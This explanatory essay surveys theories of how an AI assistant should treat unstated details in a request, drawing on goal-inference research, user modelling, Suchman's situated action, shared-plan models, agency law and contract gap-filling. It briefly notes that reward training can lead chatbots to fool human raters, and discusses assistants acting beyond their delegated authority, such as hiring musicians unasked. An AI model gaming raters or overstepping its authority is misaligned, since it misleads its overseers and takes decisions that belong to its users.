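An assistant helping with the dinner would need the same tolerance. Suppose the user pays a deposit on a hall and then finds it has no kitchen. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the user may have looked only far enough ahead to see that the hall was free, whereas an observer who expects efficient planning might conclude that the user never wanted a sit-down meal.

This model therefore incorporates much of the planning theory, including partial plans that people extend as they go. But the plans are partial only about the route to a goal that is complete from the start, and the observer chooses among a finite list of final goals. The researchers name both the finite list and the lack of hierarchy among goals as limitations.

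Their 2024 program also uses language as evidence. It models the person as making a joint plan for both partners and then mentioning a few important parts of it aloud. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan. The program combines this with the evidence from the person's actions and chooses the act with the lowest expected cost. It leaves its own actions out of the evidence, because otherwise it might infer from having done nothing so far that nobody needed its help.

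In one test, a simulated person puts three plates on a dinner table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but the assistant can infer that it should bring three of each. In another, the person asks for one red key when the likely goal requires two, and the assistant picks up both. Across 30 maze puzzles, the program assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. One hundred people who judged the puzzles averaged 0.67. The program had to consider every possible goal and plan, which would be infeasible for a real party.

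### General user models

When someone organises a dinner on a laptop, much of the evidence about their preferences is in emails, calendars and browser tabs. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a program that watches what a person does on a computer and keeps a list of plain-English statements about them. Each statement has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a link to its evidence. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the program might record with confidence 1.0 that a friend has invited the user to a wedding, and with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

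A language model proposes these statements, retrieves older ones on the same subject and revises them. In one example, the program has recorded with moderate confidence that a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it infers with full confidence that ice cream recipes regularly distract this user. The language model generates the confidence number directly, without a calculation like the one for the three restaurants. Shaikh and colleagues say only that one can loosely interpret such updates as Bayesian.

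The researchers tested the program on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged about 76% of its statements about them to be true. They checked the program's confidence in each statement using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, with a true statement counting as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, and a version that could not retrieve older statements scored 0.36. Participants confirmed every statement that had the highest confidence, and most of the error came from underconfidence. But one person's model learned false interests from a phishing email.

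The researchers also built an assistant on the model and gave it to five people for five days. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. The model had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so the assistant offered a few ideas for their honeymoon and left the rest of the itinerary alone. The useful inference here was about who should decide, which a longer list of favourite hotels would not have shown.

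Later systems try to infer more than facts and habits. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the motives behind what people do. Their example is a student who gets a chatbot to do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. They argue that asking people what they need often doesn't help, because people struggle to explain it. On this view, these people have latent preferences, which exist before they choose but which they can't yet state. The program groups observations that seem unrelated, infers a motive from each group, and then repeats the process on the motives. On a scale from −3 to 3, its statements averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for those of a general user model. They averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with the general model's 1.72, but the researchers don't think accuracy was sacrificed. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026)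 goes further and connects what people do on screen to what they are striving for in life.

High ratings are harder to interpret here than for the emails. People know whether they have a friend's wedding to go to, but when they agree with a statement about their motives that had never occurred to them, they may be recognising something true or accepting a plausible story.

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, avoid part of this problem by learning from what users do next. Their assistant, Coco, guesses the user's immediate goal from screenshots and decides whether to offer help. It treats an accepted offer as approval and a dismissed one as disapproval. It also looks back for moments when it offered no help and the user then got stuck. When ten people used it for a week, the F1 score for its timing rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with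 both unwanted offers and missed chances to help. Coco therefore got much better at judging when people wanted help, but the score doesn't measure how often it was right about their goals.

### Questions, uncertainty and measurement

The most obvious attraction of inference is that it saves the user from answering questions. Shaikh and colleagues describe an author who types "help me with this section". An ordinary chatbot asks which section, but one with access to the general user model already has that information, along with what the author has been reading and what their adviser suggested, so it can start on a draft.

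Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this kind of inference with a robot that helps somebody cook. The person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts on one of 30 recipes without naming it. In 967 simulated meals, averaging about 23 steps, existing methods took between 11 and 13 wrong steps per meal. The new robot combined the person's words with their actions and took 4.9 without asking anything. When the researchers let it ask questions if its uncertainty was high enough to justify an interruption, it asked about two per meal and took between 3.1 and 4.1 wrong steps, depending on the language model, so most of the improvement over existing methods came from inference.

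Supporters also value having a principled way to act under uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues complain that chatbots are usually trained by rewarding single replies that human raters like, which gives them little reason to ask or hedge when a request is ambiguous and can reward them for fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the user's true goal, so it benefits from keeping several possibilities open until it has better evidence. Zhang and colleagues also train a language model to consider several possibilities. They reward it for proposing goals that explain what a person did, with a bonus for spreading its probability over several goals, and don't need anyone to label what the person was thinking.

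An assistant that considers several goals the person might have can also look for an action that suits more than one of them, such as choosing the Greek restaurant. In one of the 2024 maze puzzles, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

Finally, if there is a right answer, researchers can measure how close an assistant gets to it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines "assistance regret", which compares the reward a human and an assistant earn over many rounds with a set fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses a flight-booking task in which a simulated user cares to different degrees about departure time, duration,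 stops and price. After each round, the assistant sees which flight the user liked best. Researchers can then compare a language model with an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The flight-booking study gets such a precise standard by keeping the user's preferences constant from round to round. The cooking study likewise gives each simulated cook a recipe before the meal begins, although Ghose and colleagues note that real cooking goals can emerge along the way. They list the fixed goal as a limitation and suggest testing the robot with people who change their minds as they cook.

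## The view that plans guide action but do not contain it

Suchman argues that a plan is only one of several things that help people work out what to do. A cook who changes her mind at the stove is a problem for an experimenter who has given her a recipe, but Suchman treats this as normal behavior. People often can't say precisely what result they want until they come across one they like, and then they describe it as what they were aiming at all along. On this view, even the phrase "filling in a plan" is misleading, because it suggests that a complete plan would contain the action.

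Her best-known example, from the 1987 book version of her thesis, is a canoeist about to go down rapids. The canoeist may stop above them and plan a route in detail, but once the canoe is in the current, getting through depends on skill. In a passage quoted in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, she says the plan's purpose is to orient the canoeist, not to get the canoe through the rapids.

Suchman opens her thesis with two navigators described by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European plots a course and works to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning goes into it.

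Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, and a plan can likewise be vague because the person using it can see what it refers to. Suchman thinks this vagueness suits plans to circumstances that nobody can foresee, whereas researchers in artificial intelligence had treated it as a fault to correct.

### The photocopier study

Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), Xerox had adopted the idea that if users could not understand a machine, designers could build one that understood the users. Its customers had complained that a large photocopier was too complicated. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices and ended up as confused as they were, so she turned to video.

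She filmed people using the copier and its computerised help system for the first time, leaving them alone to do jobs that had caused trouble in real offices. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because partners tell each other what they think is going on. Her transcripts have four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, how the machine responded, and the designers' reason for that response.

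The help system asked users about the job, used their answers to select a plan, and then displayed instructions one step at a time. Its sensors detected only a few things, such as whether a cover was open. After each change, it worked backwards from the last step of the plan to find the point the users had reached.

This sometimes worked well. One pair restarted a job to shrink the copies. The system had no record of their first attempt, but it skipped the steps they had already done because the cover was still closed.

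When the same pair restarted for another reason, the method failed. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, users first had to make an unbound master copy and then copy that. The pair had made their master, but the pages of the final copies came out in the wrong order. They tried again, still describing the job as copying a bound document. That was true of the whole job but not of the part they were doing, and the system told them to start on the master. One of them expected it to move on once it "realizes that we've done all that". They tried to fool it by opening and closing part of the machine, and finally told it that the document was not bound.

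Other users got stuck in a loop. The instruction was to slide a cover to the left, but they shut the whole hinged unit they had just opened. That returned the machine to its starting state, so it again displayed the instruction to open the unit. One pair took this for the next step and concluded that they had closed the cover correctly. Another pair escaped when one of them noticed the word "slide" on the screen.

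In a third case, a user had several loose pages to copy but put only the first in the feeder. The machine made four copies of it, and the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake. The screen showed that the copies were ready, and the user took this as confirmation. The user then put in the second page, and the machine waited for someone to remove it.

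These recordings are good evidence that a stated goal and a few sensor readings are not enough to tell what somebody is doing, but weaker evidence that plans don't direct action. This is because the copier had only one plan for each job and could not hear its users, whereas the inference programs described earlier allow for several possible goals, and some also use what people say. Suchman discusses a simpler remedy, a check that the feeder holds more than one page, but says it would only be a substitute for hearing the users talk, and that other versions of the problem would be harder to check for.

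Hearing people talk has its own risks, because listeners easily find purposes in what they hear. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers, and when two answers clashed, some decided that the counsellor had learned more and reconsidered. A user's impression that an assistant has understood the plan is therefore poor evidence that it has.

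In Suchman's account, conversation works because people notice and repair misunderstandings as they go, so they don't need to identify each other's plans reliably in advance. An assistant that follows her account would report its work on the sister's dinner so that the user can spot problems. If it reports "They can seat twelve, but on the terrace," the user can object to the terrace. "Your booking is complete" would be as unhelpful as the copier's message that the copies were ready.

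### Plans as programs and plans as advice

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) apply similar ideas to the design of artificial agents. They contrast two ways of using a plan. An agent can treat the plan as a program and carry out each step mechanically, returning to the planner if something goes wrong. Or it can treat the plan as communication, like directions from a friend, and work out what the directions mean in each new situation.

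They give four objections to treating plans as programs. Making such a plan can take an impossible amount of computation, and other people's actions can spoil it. The plan has to specify details that a more sensible agent could handle alone. Finally, the agent has to match the plan's words to things in the world. An instruction to put block A on block B is easy to follow if every block carries a bar code, but finding the right suitcase at an airport can take any amount of background knowledge.

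Subplans don't fully solve the problem of detail. A planner can work with large steps and leave the rest to a library of ready-made subplans, but these are very hard to write because each has to produce its intended result whatever the circumstances.

As an example of plans as communication, Agre and Chapman gave three people directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions included crossing Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and mentioned neither a detour around a fence nor a car park that people could cut across. All three reached the station without difficulty. Agre and Chapman also relied on them to ignore an instruction to walk down a street if the street turned out to be full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

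They also filmed pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. Some waited for a doorway, turned right first to kill a monster that would have shot them in the back, or went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. If the only sensible turn was to the right, a player might assume the partner had misspoken and go right. The partners didn't regard any of this as disobedience.

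An assistant can learn from these players that doing what the user asked sometimes means departing from the literal words. If the user says "book the Greek place for eight" and the restaurant only has a table at 8:15, a sensible helper would probably take it. But the players were skilled, looked at the same screen and could correct each other within seconds. An assistant that can't see the user's circumstances has more reason to check its reading of an instruction with the user.

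Agre and Chapman had already built a program, Pengi, that acts without any plan. It plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Sometimes the penguin has to kick a cube into line with a bee, walk around it and kick it again. Pengi makes the second kick because it detects a cube lined up with a bee, not because it has reached that step in a plan, so it needs no new plan if the bee has moved. It also does silly things in situations its designers had not prepared it for, and they accept that a harder game might require a plan.

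### The reply from Vera and Simon

In *Situated Action*, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (1993), the latter one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defend the idea that intelligence depends on symbols. They think its critics attacked a caricature. They define symbols as patterns that stand for something and give a system access to information about it. A system can turn what it senses into symbols and use them to produce actions. It may plan first, act without planning, or alternate constantly between sensing, thinking and acting. Its picture of the world may be incomplete or wrong.

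Vera and Simon argue that, under this definition, the programs that supposedly showed the power of situated action were symbolic. Pengi seems to fit, since it represents "the bee I am chasing" and acts differently depending on what that bee does. They also deny that symbolic programs need a fixed problem with a given set of options, and point to programs that continually revise their descriptions of the problem and the options. They think that studying how people use machines, as Suchman did, complements their own approach.

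Suchman replied in the same issue with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Her thesis already contains one possible answer. She writes that observers can always describe an action afterwards as if it had followed a rational plan, but that this reveals more about their methods of analysis than about the action. A program that reproduces what somebody did might therefore show only that the action can be described this way. This is a fair objection to models fitted after the event, though it would be weaker against a model that predicted what people would do in new circumstances.

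In another reply, also called *Situated Action*, Clancey discusses expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge. Their builders had spoken of extracting rules stored in the specialist's memory. Clancey thinks that interviews with the specialist create those rules by putting the knowledge into rule form for the first time. If he is right, a user who answers a question about the sister's dinner may also be formulating something new, even if the answer sounds like a report.

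### How much disagreement with Bratman remains

Bratman and Suchman agree about a good deal, because Bratman's plans are partial and people fill them in as they go. He doesn't claim that an intention to go down the rapids settles each stroke of the paddle. But Suchman counts even plans that people complete or modify during the action as part of the model she rejects, because that model still requires a plan before there can be action.

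Part of this dispute is about the word "plan". Gladwin wrote that the Trukese navigator sails without planning, unless one counts the intention to reach a particular island as a plan. Bratman would count that intention as a plan.

Agre and Chapman disagree more substantially with Bratman about how much authority a plan has. They put a plan on an equal footing with other resources, such as a string tied around a finger or the person's feelings, and think people continually decide afresh what to do. Bratman thinks the plan for Saturday can keep the user from even considering the table that became available on Friday. If that plan is only one resource among others, the user should weigh the two evenings again, even though eleven guests are relying on Saturday, whereas nobody relies on Pengi's next move. Bratman's account therefore fits the date of the dinner better, but Suchman's fits what the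 user does on the night when the cake arrives before the soup.

Bratman and Suchman also differ about where goals come from. In Bratman's examples, a person has an intention and then looks for ways to carry it out, whereas Suchman says the goal itself may become clear only through acting. The photocopier study doesn't test this, because its users knew from the start what copies they wanted. Studying designers would be a better test, because their aims are often open when they begin.

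### Intending as being under way

Anscombe and Thompson also reject the idea that a plan in the head causes the action, but for different reasons. They hold that anyone who intends an action is already under way with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the arguments for their view and its difficulties.

Ordinary speech gives this view some support. On Wednesday, with nothing booked, the user can say, "I'm having a dinner for my sister on Saturday." English uses the same verb form for what people are doing now, even if they never finish it. Someone can be crossing the road when a car hits them at the first step.

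The idea that intending is an early stage of doing also fits how people explain their actions. If someone asks why the user is ringing a restaurant, "I'm giving a dinner" and "I'm going to give a dinner" are equally good answers. The idea explains why people always intend to *do* something. "I intend to walk home" is hard to rephrase as an intention that some fact be true, since "I intend that I will have walked home" leaves out the walking. Finally, it accounts for the commitment in an intention, because someone who has already begun is no longer deliberating about whether to begin.

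None of these arguments is decisive. A philosopher who thinks intentions are mental states can reply that intentions represent actions in order to guide them, and that they can guide only what a person can do.

The view also has trouble with intentions that need no preparation. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has nothing to do until then. Thompson could reply that this person has made extremely slight progress, but then it is hard to say what would count as not having started.

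Mistakes are harder to account for. Suppose someone intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. Either they are no longer in the process of doing what they intend, and so have an intention without an action in progress, or they are still in the process of doing something that has become impossible.

Open choices raise the most serious difficulty about partial plans. The encyclopedia mentions someone who intends to drink wine or beer, and someone who intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. Likewise, a user may intend to book either the Greek restaurant or the French one. Saying that this user is on the way to booking a restaurant, though natural, leaves out the decision against the Italian one. Bratman can simply say that the user has settled part of the question.

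A helper who accepts Thompson's view joins an action that has already begun. The helper can usefully ask what the user is doing and what they have done so far, and treat a missing detail as a stage they have not reached. The helper also has to recognise when the user has made a mistake. In an example of Anscombe's, which Suchman retells from John Searle, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list. But if the man was supposed to buy bacon and bought pork chops, changing his shopping list won't help, because the mistake is in what he did. If the user pays a deposit at the Thai restaurant that cooks with peanuts, an assistant that works like the detective will record a taste for Thai food, but one that is helping with the sister's dinner should ask whether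 the user has forgotten the allergy.

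## The view that whoever fills a gap is using delegated authority

On the fourth view of missing details, the main question about a gap is who may settle it. Suppose the user asks a secretary to book the sister's dinner, and a colleague overhears. If the colleague books a table, that is interference, even if the colleague knows the user's tastes better and the secretary would have found a worse table. What the user has in mind still matters, but partly as evidence about who may settle the gap.

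No single philosopher is responsible for this view. Its best-developed parts come from research on collaborative planning and from legal and economic studies of what people may do on one another's behalf.

### Planning with a partner

Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans model sets out what people must believe and intend when they plan something together. Suppose the user and the sister's husband are giving the dinner jointly. They need a recipe that each accepts and knows the other accepts, though it can be as partial as "book a restaurant, order a cake, get her there". Each must intend that the two of them give the dinner. For each step they have assigned, one of them must have a plan, and the other must intend that this person succeed. If the recipe has gaps, they must also be committed to completing it together.

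The model depends on the difference between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. People can intend to perform only their own actions, and doing so commits them to working out the means. If the husband agrees to order the cake, he intends to order it, and the user intends that he be able to. The user doesn't have to think about bakeries, but must not knowingly make plans that would get in his way, such as borrowing his car on the afternoon he has to collect the cake. In Grosz and Kraus's own example, Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan. Once Kate knows that Dan is making lasagna, she can't intend to make spinach squares that need the pan. Intending that a partner succeed also gives people a reason to consider helping. For example, Dan might chop an extra onion for Kate while chopping his own.

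Partners don't need to know the details of each other's steps. Dan must believe that Kate has some recipe for the appetiser and can carry it out, but only Kate has to know which recipe it is. Similarly, the user may not know what the cake will look like and still have nothing to decide. But partners who don't know these details can miss conflicts. Kate might plan to use all the mushrooms without knowing that Dan's lasagna needs some, and the husband might order a cake that the restaurant won't let him bring in.

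Some details belong to the joint plan itself. Grosz and Hunsberger (2006), in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, discuss open parameters, values that a plan needs but doesn't yet have, such as the place of a dinner. They require partners to change their intentions about the joint activity only in line with a group decision. Otherwise one partner might intend dinner at Martha's house while another intends dinner at Larry's. People can make such decisions by voting, or by nodding and winking. Computer agents need an explicit procedure that specifies what each agent may propose and when, which replies count as a decision, and how everyone learns the result.

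When a group gives a task to one member, the requirement no longer applies to how that member does it. The member is then "the only relevant decision maker". A group can also give one member the authority to decide on its behalf.

Bratman's account of shared activity builds cooperation into what each person intends. Each intends that we act because of our intentions and in a way that fits them together. Grosz and Hunsberger instead keep the intention simple ("that we make dinner") and restrict who may revise it. On their account, two people could both intend "that we have dinner on Saturday" and still not be planning together, if each feels free to change the plan alone.

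The joint plan leaves the surprise undecided, so neither the user nor the husband may settle it alone. The user therefore can't delegate the choice to an assistant. Even an assistant that knew exactly what the user wanted would overstep by sending the sister an invitation. Someone who sees missing details as hidden preferences could reply that the user also prefers not to upset the husband, and that the reward function should include this preference. That might produce the right behaviour, but only because the reward function would then include a fact about who gets to decide.

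People can also contract out a step. In Grosz and Kraus's example, Dan wants Tony to make the noodles for his lasagna and offers an evening of child care in return. Dan must believe the offer will get Tony to make them. He must also intend to make the offer and intend that Tony be able to make the noodles. He doesn't control how Tony makes them, and his own plan can be complete before Tony has worked that out. The commitment is one-way, since Tony doesn't have to care how the lasagna turns out. A user who pays a restaurant's deposit is in much the same position as Dan.

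Agency law describes a helper somewhere between a partner and a contractor, which seems to fit an assistant better than either role. A partner would have a say in whether the dinner is a surprise, and that seems too much for an assistant. But an assistant does seem to need some commitment to the sister's having a good evening, which a contractor like Tony would lack.

### Authority in agency law

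In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the American rules, and courts often follow it, though it isn't binding. It defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent, so a booking program doesn't obviously qualify. The rules are still a useful model, because lawyers have had to work out in detail what a helper may do when the instructions don't cover a situation.

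An agent has actual authority to take a step if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has expressed to them, that the principal wants them to take it. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, this authority covers what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply. It also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. Lawyers often call the unstated part implied authority. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol for the trip at the principal's expense, but not a games console. An assistant booking the dinner could presumably give the restaurant the user's phone number, but it could not hire a string quartet.

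Under the Restatement's standard of reasonableness, an agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction should follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. In an Open Casebook exercise, Anne manages a photographer's business. The photographer has authorised her to endorse and deposit cheques, and she understands that she may not bind him in other ways. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Under the Restatement's standard, Anne seems to have no authority to give up the claims, although she may deposit cheques. An assistant would face a similar problem if the restaurant's confirmation page included a promise to spend a minimum amount.

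Authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the sister goes into hospital on Thursday, an assistant that knows this should not pay the rest of the bill in advance on Friday.

*Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a law textbook, gives a practical argument for implied authority. If an agent could do only what the principal had expressly authorised, describing the job would take too much effort, and other people would be reluctant to deal with the agent. Under that rule, the user would have to expressly authorise the phone call, the deposit and the spelling of the sister's name.

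These rules separate having authority from being right about what someone wants. Suppose an assistant reads ten years of the user's emails and correctly infers that the user would love a string quartet. It still has no authority to hire one if nothing the user has expressed to it suggests that hiring musicians is part of its job. Conversely, if the user writes "Saturday" but means the Saturday after this one, an assistant that reasonably books this Saturday has acted with authority and got the wrong day. If missing details were only hidden preferences, an assistant that hired the quartet would have done better than the one that booked the wrong Saturday.

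Even with these rules, an agent has to infer the principal's objectives to know which acts are incidental to them. An assistant with undoubted authority to pick the restaurant may also choose badly, for example by picking one that cooks everything in peanut oil when the user has a peanut allergy. How to handle an unstated detail like the allergy depends mainly on what the user already knows, which can't be determined from a theory of authority.

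Agency law deals with part of this problem through a duty of loyalty. The agent must act for the principal's benefit, so an assistant that is free to choose the restaurant may not choose one because it pays a commission. The user can consent to the commission, but only if the assistant deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the user's judgment.

The principal also bears much of the loss when things go wrong. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that the law lets principals act through agents but doesn't let them escape the consequences of their choices. If the assistant orders a non-refundable set menu within its authority, the user owes the money. The user may owe it even if the assistant had no authority, provided the user gave the restaurant good reason to think it did. A user therefore has reason to care about the limits of an assistant's authority before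 it makes a mistake.

### Contracts with terms left open

People also leave gaps in their agreements, often on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

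Economists have several explanations for gaps in contracts. People can't foresee everything, and it takes time and money to think about unlikely events and write terms for them. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. Sometimes the parties could write a fuller contract but would rather renegotiate once they know more, or leave the matter to a court that will have better information. A party may also keep quiet about a problem because raising it would give away something valuable. A user who doesn't specify the table is saving effort, while one who means to think about the surprise on Thursday is more like a party planning to renegotiate.

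When a contract dispute reaches court, the judge may have to fill a gap in the contract with a default rule, which applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The usual aim is to supply the term that most parties would have wanted, so that they don't have to write it themselves. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods leaves out the price, American courts can supply a reasonable one.

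Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a rule that at least one party would not want. Such a rule, which they called a penalty default, gives the parties a reason to state the term themselves. For example, courts generally refuse to enforce a sales contract that leaves out the quantity. The parties can easily state the quantity, whereas a court would have trouble working it out afterwards.

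A penalty default can also make one party reveal something to the other. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The owners could not recover their lost profits because they had not made clear to the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft. The rule gives customers with unusually urgent cargo a reason to say so in advance, when the carrier can still take extra care or charge more.

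Both kinds of rule have counterparts in the design of assistants. An assistant that books half past seven unless the user says otherwise uses a default that most people would accept. One that refuses to confirm any booking until the user answers a question about allergies uses something like a penalty default. This works well for the nut allergy, because the user knows about it and can easily say so, but less well for the surprise. Ayres and Gertner assume that somebody has information to reveal, but a user who hasn't decided has none, and might make up an answer to get past the form.

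Good defaults are also hard to write for people in very different situations. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, observe that judges developed only a few default rules over the centuries, and that these work in almost any context. Under one of them, a court needs only the market price and the contract price to calculate damages. Later drafters tried to do more, but Schwartz and Scott argue that they lacked the local knowledge to write efficient rules and supplied broad standards instead. A company that sets one default for all parties of twelve has the same problem. An assistant with access to the user's calendar knows more and could probably choose a better default for this user, but that knowledge would not by itself give it the right to choose for them.

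According to Stone's *Democratic Defaults* (2026), Richard Craswell argued in 1989 that theories which justify contract law by the morality of promising don't determine how courts should fill gaps in contracts. If the parties promised nothing about hurricanes, their duty to keep promises doesn't settle what happens if one strikes. Similarly, an intention to hold a dinner doesn't settle whether it will be a surprise, so whoever decides that needs some other basis.

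### Applying contract theory to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. Designers, like people drafting contracts, can't think of every circumstance and don't know how to specify some of the things they care about. The researchers conclude that mistakes in the reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

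They borrow a result from economics about who should have authority when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In the standard models, the parties produce the most value together if authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the result. This argument is about efficiency, and it doesn't fit a birthday very well. The assistant's choices might affect the evening more than anything the user does from now on, but it would be odd to conclude that the assistant should decide what kind of birthday the sister has.

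The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is the ability to get one's choice carried out. A user who can veto any restaurant, but hears about only one and has no time to look for others, has formal authority over the choice, while the assistant has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole also show that closer supervision can discourage an agent from learning about the options, because the agent expects a well-informed principal to intervene. A principal can therefore sometimes do better by staying uninformed. A human secretary might well stop researching restaurants if the user overruled every suggestion. Whether an AI assistant would do the same depends on what its training rewards.

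### When the authority is unclear too

The main objection to the fourth view is that people also leave gaps when they grant authority. "Book a dinner for my sister's fortieth" specifies neither the hour nor who may choose it. If the assistant has to infer who may choose from what the user is thinking, the theory seems to become one about inferring preferences again. The user may not have thought about who may choose, in which case the assistant's authority is undecided. And if the assistant needs a further grant of authority to interpret the first, that grant may be incomplete too.

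SharedPlans has a formal version of this problem. Grosz and Kraus require anyone who intends to carry out a partial plan to have a full plan for completing it. They point out that if this second plan could also be partial, it might need a third plan to complete it, and so on without end. They avoid this by allowing the full plan to be very loose. Kate's might be to wait until later and then decide whether to call her mother, look in a cookbook or make an old favourite. Likewise, Grosz and Hunsberger's partners need an accepted way of making decisions before they can make any. These requirements are reasonable in a model, but they don't explain where real people get their shared understanding of who decides.

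The best reply to the objection is that roles and customs supply much of that understanding. If Pat hires Anne as an auctioneer to sell some goods, Anne doesn't need to work out what Pat is thinking to know that she may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers normally sell things. The law textbook lists the customs of the business and the parties' relationship among the sources of implied authority.

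Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and then a vase appears in its path. If its reward function counts only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes and doesn't mention vases still walks around it, because she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it and that she might have to pay for it. She and her employer can rely on these norms when they make the agreement, even if neither has thought about vases. The researchers conclude that AI systems will also need ways to consult norms outside their reward functions.

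This reply stops the regress in many ordinary cases, but custom doesn't always give a clear answer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the worker's duty is less obvious if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, or if the vase is sacred to those patients. So they don't recommend writing one community's norms into the machine. Custom is also less help when a role is new. People have had much less time to work out what a chatbot may do with someone's inbox than what a secretary may do with an employer's diary.

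Still, custom is often a better guide to who should decide than to what they should choose. An assistant could not learn from custom whether this particular sister would enjoy a surprise, but most people would agree that the hosts should decide, and that a booking service should not, even if it guessed correctly. The Restatement requires agents to act only within their actual authority. In a less clear case, such as whether to accept a table on the terrace, an assistant following that rule would accept only if it reasonably believed, from what the user had told it, that the user wanted it to make that choice.

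## How much should be settled before acting

The four views disagree about whether an undecided detail is a fault in a plan. AI researchers have tested parts of this disagreement by building programs that differ in how much they decide in advance and comparing their results.

### Least-commitment planning

A least-commitment planner puts off each decision until it has to make it. It orders two steps only when one could otherwise spoil the other. It leaves variables open, such as which vehicle to use, until another part of the plan requires a particular value.

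Suppose that on Saturday the user has to get the cake to the restaurant, return a van to the sister's husband and ring the florist. The user also owns a small car. Working backwards from delivering the cake, the planner adds the step "drive the cake over in vehicle x", which requires the user to have vehicle x at the time. It records this dependence as a causal link, without choosing between the van and the car. It then adds the other two errands without fixing an order.

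Next, the planner checks whether any step could break a causal link. Returning the van would spoil the delivery if x is the van and the return comes first. While x could still be the car, the planner can leave this possible conflict unresolved. But when it reaches the requirement that the cake fit in the vehicle, it finds that only the van is tall enough. It now has to set x to the van and put the delivery before the return. The call to the florist conflicts with nothing, so the user can make it at any time.

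Leaving steps unordered can save a planner a lot of searching. Ten steps can go in 3,628,800 different orders, and a planner that picks one early may have to undo much of its work. But Minton, Bresina and Drummond compared two closely matched planners in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* (1994) and concluded that the advantage of leaving steps unordered can depend critically on how the planner searches and on the structure of the problem.

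*FLECS* (Veloso and Stone, 1995) describes a planner that can either delay ordering its steps or commit to them early. When it commits to a step, it simulates the result, so it plans the rest with an updated picture of the world. In one set of painting problems, the brush never comes quite clean, so the painter has to work from light colours to dark ones. When the planner committed early, it often put a dark colour first, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of goals. When it delayed, the time grew roughly linearly, because it collected all the colours before ordering them.

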